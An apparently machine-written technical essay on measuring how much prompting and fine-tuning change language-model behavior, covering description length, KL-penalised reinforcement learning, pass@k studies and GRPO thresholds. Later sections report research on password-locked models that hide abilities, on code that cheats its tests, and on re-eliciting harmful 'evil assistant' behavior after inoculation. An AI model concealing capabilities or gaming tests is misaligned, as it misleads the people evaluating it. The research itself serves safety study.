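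One of Donoway and colleagues' toy models explains how the measure could distinguish teaching from elicitation. A task has K equally common concepts, and the model learns each one from a single example. Before that, an answer involving the concept costs Δ more bits than it does afterwards. After n examples, a share of about e^(−n/K) of the concepts is still unknown. The extra cost of the training answers comes to KΔ(1 − e^(−n/K)), and the extra cost of each test answer is Δe^(−n/K). Therefore

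EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)].

If there are 100 concepts and each unfamiliar one takes 5 extra bits, the first ten examples take about 47.6 extra bits. After those examples, 90 percent of the concepts are still unfamiliar to the model, so ten new answers would take 45.2 extra bits, and the EDL is only 2.3 bits. Most of what Alice has sent does not yet help with new questions.

For elicitation, suppose instead that the model has already learned all 100 concepts and needs only one example to identify the task. The initial and final losses are the same as before, but only the first answer takes 5 extra bits to encode, so the EDL stays at 5 bits however many examples follow.

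| Training examples | Concepts seen (teaching) | EDL, teaching (bits) | Per example | EDL, elicitation (bits) | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | 132 | 1.32 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 179 | 83% | 267 | 1.49 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 99% | 480 | 0.96 | 5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 500 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.005 |

Donoway and colleagues propose two signs of elicitation: a small total EDL relative to the improvement, and an EDL per example that falls from the start. In teaching, the total is large and the EDL per example may rise before it falls.

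The second sign is easy to miss. In the toy model, the EDL per example peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept. If a new ability had only three concepts, the peak would come at about five examples, and a study whose smallest training set had 100 examples would show only the decline. Learning the answer format can also distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. A very low learning rate can increase the EDL even if the model already has the ability, because it keeps the losses high during the first pass.

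In their theoretical paper, Donoway and colleagues summarize supporting results from a companion study of arithmetic and reasoning in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple stories. In the most direct test, first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication made later training on a related task look like elicitation and require roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is stronger evidence than a difference between tasks that merely seem familiar or unfamiliar, because the researchers created the latent ability themselves. The theoretical paper doesn't include the underlying data.

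### Targets, charges and computability

These measures all give results in bits, but the numbers are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Target | What it counts | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest sampling program (Pass) | An exact string | Bits of randomness | Exact calculation; surprisal is within 2 bits |
| Prompt value (Pass) | An exact string | Surprisal saved, with no charge for the prompt | Two passes of the model |
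| Prompt value with thinking (Pass) | An exact string or a checker's verdict | Surprisal and computation saved | Estimate from sampled chains of thought |
| Task complexity (Vergara-Browne and colleagues) | A score on a distribution of inputs | Code, prompts, training data and weight updates | Upper bounds only |
| Excess description length (Donoway and colleagues) | The answers in a fine-tuning task | Information absorbed from the training answers | One training run and a test set |

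Task complexity does not account for running time, so a short program that fine-tunes a model for days gives a lower value than a longer one that works immediately. Adding Levin's logarithmic term for running time would hardly change this. A program that takes 1,000 times as long would add only about 10 bits, which is negligible when programs have thousands or millions of bits. A study would have to report computation separately from program length to show how much fine-tuning requires.

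## What likelihood and promptability say about fine-tuning

How much training a behavior needs depends heavily on where the examples come from. In supervised fine-tuning, people supply the outputs and the model learns to predict them, so the training set can contain a behavior that the model would never have sampled. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores outputs that the model writes itself, so a behavior can't be rewarded until the model produces it.

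### Supplied and sampled examples

Suppose that training can change only the captain's log-odds, s, and leaves both voices as they are. The captain's weight is w = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A small increase in s improves the two training objectives at these rates:

- supervised fine-tuning on an answer y: P(captain | y) − w
- reinforcement learning that rewards any captain's answer: w(1 − w).

A full answer in the captain's voice identifies him almost perfectly, so the first rate is about 0.999. The second is about 0.00098, 1,024 times smaller. The supervised rate is practically the same for answers of 20 and 2,000 tokens, although their surprisals differ by almost 4,000 bits.

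Supervised learning can therefore work even when sampling rarely produces the behavior. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated Llama 3's errors on the cipher task, for example. A behavior that is new to the model, like the invented dialect, can still need many examples, because training then has to change the voices themselves.

In reinforcement learning, a captain's answer appears once in 1,024 samples on average. The chance of at least one in 64 samples is 1 − (1 − 1/1,024)⁶⁴, or about 6 percent. A behavior with a surprisal of 20 bits appears about once in a million samples on average. The 410-bit surprisal of a particular answer is irrelevant because every captain's answer earns the reward. It would matter only if the reward required that exact answer.

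### The best policy under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a yes-or-no reward, training then looks for the output distribution q that maximizes

q(S) − b × KL(q ‖ a),

where S is the set of successful outputs, a is the base model's distribution and b is the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the solution from the distribution

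p_b(y) = a(y) × e^(v(y)/b) / Z,

where v(y) is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective then equals b × [ln Z − KL(q ‖ p_b)]. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice is q = p_b.

This solution multiplies the probability of every success by e^(1/b)/Z and that of every failure by 1/Z. If we add up each group and divide one total by the other, Z cancels, which leaves

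ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + 1/b.

The captain starts at −6.93 nats (−10 bits), so raising his rate to one half requires 1/b to be 6.93, which makes the penalty b about 0.144. Raising it to 99 percent takes 11.5 nats, or a penalty of 0.087. The calculation depends only on the behavior rate, not on the likelihoods of individual answers.

The formula describes the best policy, but not whether training would find it. A penalty of 0.001 allows a shift of 1,000 nats, or 1,443 bits, which is more than enough to make a 410-bit answer practically certain if no other answer earned the reward. But the model would never sample that answer, so training would have no success to learn from.

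Similar results hold for training that proceeds in steps. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that with a KL penalty, the success rate approaches a value that is always above the starting rate and depends on both that rate and the penalty. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes learning as a series of additions to the log-odds.

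The shift is different if the reward is for at least one success in k attempts, an objective that *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes. The log-odds then rise by k(1 − p′)^(k−1)/b, where p′ is the final success rate. With 16 attempts and a penalty of 0.144, the captain's rate would stop at about 18 percent instead of 50. At that rate, at least one of the 16 attempts includes a captain 96 percent of the time, so raising the rate further would add little reward.

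As the penalty approaches zero, the best policy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to successes, in which all the captain's answers would keep their original proportions. Dymetman argues that real networks usually can't represent this distribution exactly, and that a weak penalty then favors models that repeat a few successful answers. With no penalty, a model that always gives the same captain's answer earns the full reward. Training can therefore make the behavior more frequent while eliminating most of the ways the base model would have shown it.

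### Whether training finds new solutions

The starting rate is central to a dispute about mathematical reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. It used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. With 32-billion-parameter models and 128 attempts, the base model solved about 9 percentage points more of a test called Minerva than the trained model did.

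Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. As further evidence, they calculated the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model's answers were at least as predictable under the base model as many of its own.

This perplexity test is much weaker evidence than the pass@k results. It covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, so a long answer can have low perplexity even if the base model would choose its method only once in 1,000 attempts.

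The same study found a different pattern for distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts shown. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of training, since the distilled model didn't have to find the solutions it learned from.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the methods used by Qwen3-14B-Base and a version of it trained on mathematics problems. They collected 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions, and another language model grouped the answers by method, such as searching through every possibility or simplifying the problem algebraically. The trained model used fewer methods per question, averaging 2.66 compared with the base model's 3.24. But 487 of its 3,840 answers, or 12.7 percent, used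 a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

Sixteen answers are too few to show that a route is new. A route the base model takes 5 percent of the time is missing from 44 percent of sets of 16 answers, and one it takes 1 percent of the time is missing from 85 percent. If a route doesn't appear in 16 answers, we can say with 95 percent confidence only that the base model takes it less than about 17 percent of the time.

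Even two sets of answers from the same model would differ. Suppose a base model takes one route 85 percent of the time and each of 15 others 1 percent of the time. Sixteen answers would contain 3.2 routes on average, close to the number that Cheng and colleagues measured. In a second set, 12.8 percent of the answers would on average follow routes missing from the first. The 12.7 percent could arise without any new routes.

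Some individual changes are much too large to be chance. For one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used binary search, which is faster. This is good evidence that training made binary search more common, though the base model may already have used it occasionally. Cheng and colleagues interpret their results similarly. In their theory, training changes how often a model chooses each strategy, which can increase or reduce the number of problems it solves without adding any strategies.

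### Gains and losses with many attempts

Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that search for information. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already post-trained. Their "bridge" questions require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. The table shows how many questions each trained model gained or lost relative to its starting model.

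| Test | Questions | Attempts | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (Cheng and colleagues) | 30 | 1,024 | 0 | 2 |
| AIME 2025, mathematics (Cheng and colleagues) | 30 | 1,024 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeContests, after training on mathematics and code (Cheng and colleagues) | 377 | 1,024 | 12 | 22 |
| Bridge questions (Zhai and colleagues) | 100 | 64 | 5 | 1 |

If gains and losses were equally likely, differences of these sizes would not be unusual. With six changes, for example, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22 percent of the time. But some changes on single questions are unmistakable. The base model solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and the trained model never solved it. On another problem, the base model had no successes and the trained model had 74, though the base model's true success rate could still be as high as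 0.29 percent.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, meaning that it solved problems the original model could not solve with any number of attempts. Sixty-four failed attempts can't establish that, since a model that succeeds 4 percent of the time would still fail all 64 about 7 percent of the time. Sampling from the full distribution gives every finite answer some probability, so it is only useful to compare models at a stated number of attempts. Their own explanation for the gains is that training favored the agent's existing strategies that more often led to correct answers.

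The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is better supported. Zhai and colleagues trained another copy on expert demonstrations for the same 200 problems, and it gained three bridge questions and lost seven. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the supervised one did not, while the reverse happened once. The supervised model also produced far fewer distinct search sequences, 14.7 per question, down from the original 40.1. Training on supplied examples can teach a rare behavior, but it can also displace useful behaviors missing from the examples.

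### Counting successes before training

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the starting rate in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on records of a text game, so they could control how often the models saw each action. In the game, a key usually opens a locked chest. If the key keeps failing, the lock may have changed, and it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. The researchers varied how often the training records showed a player switching tools at the right time, then trained the models with GRPO.

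Under GRPO, a group of attempts has no effect if all of them fail or all of them succeed. For each base model, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the chance that an attempt would switch tools and win. From this they estimated how many groups in the whole training run would contain at least one such success. This number predicted which runs would learn to switch:

- with about 10 successful groups expected, one run in ten learned
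- with about 35, half did
- with about 80, nine in ten did.

The total number of attempts alone was a poorer predictor of whether a run learned. With the same total, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4 attempts, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. A second success in the same group adds little, so large groups waste some successes.

None of 90 runs learned to switch when the training records showed the switch in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions. In these runs, training cut the small probability that the base models had given the switch by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards. At the one-in-232 level, however, the switch was still reachable with more training. With four or eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly the predicted number.

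The result also shows why the definition of the behavior matters. Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit from its successes on the other obstacles, so the rate of switching on that obstacle alone would have been too narrow a measure.

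If the same threshold applied to the captain, 35 successful groups of 16 would take about 36,000 answers. A behavior at 20 bits would take about 37 million. These figures are only illustrations, because the threshold comes from models with at most 85 million parameters in an artificial world. It also changed with the training method, and a lower learning rate changed it by a factor of two to three. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to prepare a similar test with OLMo-3-7B, a much larger model, but the model couldn't yet play whole games reliably.

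A good prompt can make much of this search unnecessary. Collecting 1,000 of the captain's answers takes about a million samples without the line about the telescope, but little more than 1,000 with it. Someone can then remove the line and use the answers for supervised fine-tuning. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the behavior's rate under the best known prompt, which may be far higher than its default rate.

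### Abilities hidden behind a password

Researchers can create a large gap between a behavior's default rate and its rate under the right prompt. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model imitated Pythia-1B without the password. Anyone who tested it with ordinary prompts would have concluded it was a poor programmer.

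They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer conveys less information and is easier to memorize. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some locked with a different password.

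Reinforcement learning also often worked, but it depended on what the model could already produce. The researchers first gave the model low-quality demonstrations and then rewarded its better answers. This recovered most of the ability only if the demonstrations were good enough.

These models show that a low default rate can greatly overstate the difficulty of supervised fine-tuning. They also show a weakness of prompt length as a practical measure, since a password may be very short but could take a long time to find, while fine-tuning on one demonstration recovers the behavior immediately. The experiment is less informative about behaviors that are rare for other reasons, because fine-tuning had hidden these models' abilities, and it may be unusually easy for more fine-tuning to undo that.

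### Training with a prompt that requests the behavior

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an unwanted behavior along with a useful one. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and leaves it out when people use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on Qwen2-7B, a base model. They trained it on programs that passed the one test shown in the problem but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without the request.

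The captain example suggests why this might work. Without a prompt, training on a captain's answer raises his log-odds at a rate of 0.999. If a prompt has already raised his weight to 99 percent, the rate is only 0.01, so training does little to make captains more common. Anthropic's theory of persona selection offers a related explanation, that following a request to misbehave is little evidence of a malicious character.

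If this is right, prompts that elicit the behavior more strongly before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations between elicitation and protection of 0.57 for cheating on code with Mixtral Instruct, 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Only the result for toxic replies came from a base model.

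Qwen2-7B was a clear exception. None of the prompts made it cheat on code before training, so their initial effect couldn't predict how well they would inoculate it, yet they reduced cheating when the researchers used them in training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the base model didn't follow the instructions. A worked example of cheating also elicited no cheating from Mixtral before training, but protected it well. A prompt's initial effect is still a useful guide to how well it will inoculate a model, but a prompt can work without one.

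The content of the prompt still matters. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, found that only prompts mentioning the behavior were effective. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts often failed to elicit harmful behavior before training, perhaps because the model refused. A weak response to a prompt may therefore reflect earlier safety training as well as the behavior's rarity.

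Inoculation lowers the default rate of a behavior but does not necessarily make it hard to reach. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two post-trained Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice in narrow fields such as medicine and finance. Such training can also make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Every training prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. After training, the smaller model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2 percent of the time without that description in the prompt, but 48.1 percent of the time with it.

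Other prompts also brought the behavior back, and their wording did not always predict which ones would. Kwon and colleagues therefore compared the network's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training prompts. For harmful answers, the rank correlation between this similarity and the behavior rate was 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in the 14-billion-parameter one. When they used the similarity of the prompts' texts instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, on writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.92 for activations, but −0.24 and −0.19 for text.

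These correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the behavior to return. The activation measure also had an advantage because the researchers selected the network layer where it worked best. Still, two prompts that look very different to a person can have similar effects on a model, so a search limited to variations of the training prompt could miss effective prompts.

### Whether prompt length predicts the cost of training

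None of these studies tests whether the length of the shortest eliciting prompt predicts how much training a behavior needs better than likelihood does. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues come closest, but their predictor is based on a behavior's success rate. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly prompts elicit a behavior, not how short an effective prompt can be, and the outcome they studied was protection against the behavior. Excess description length measures what a model learns from supervised examples, but only after training.

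There is reason to expect some connection between how easily a behavior can be prompted and how easily it can be fine-tuned. Ten tokens carry at most about 156 bits, so if they are enough to elicit a behavior, fine-tuning may not have to add much information. But fine-tuning supplies that information indirectly, through examples, and an example may convey the behavior poorly or teach something else at the same time.

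A proper test would need behaviors on which the two measures disagree, some with unlikely outputs but short eliciting prompts and others with likelier outputs but longer prompts. Researchers could then train copies of one base model until each behavior reached the same rate, and compare how many examples or samples that took. They would have to test supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and control for how often the behavior occurs under the training prompt, since a rare behavior can take few demonstrations to teach but a great many samples to find.
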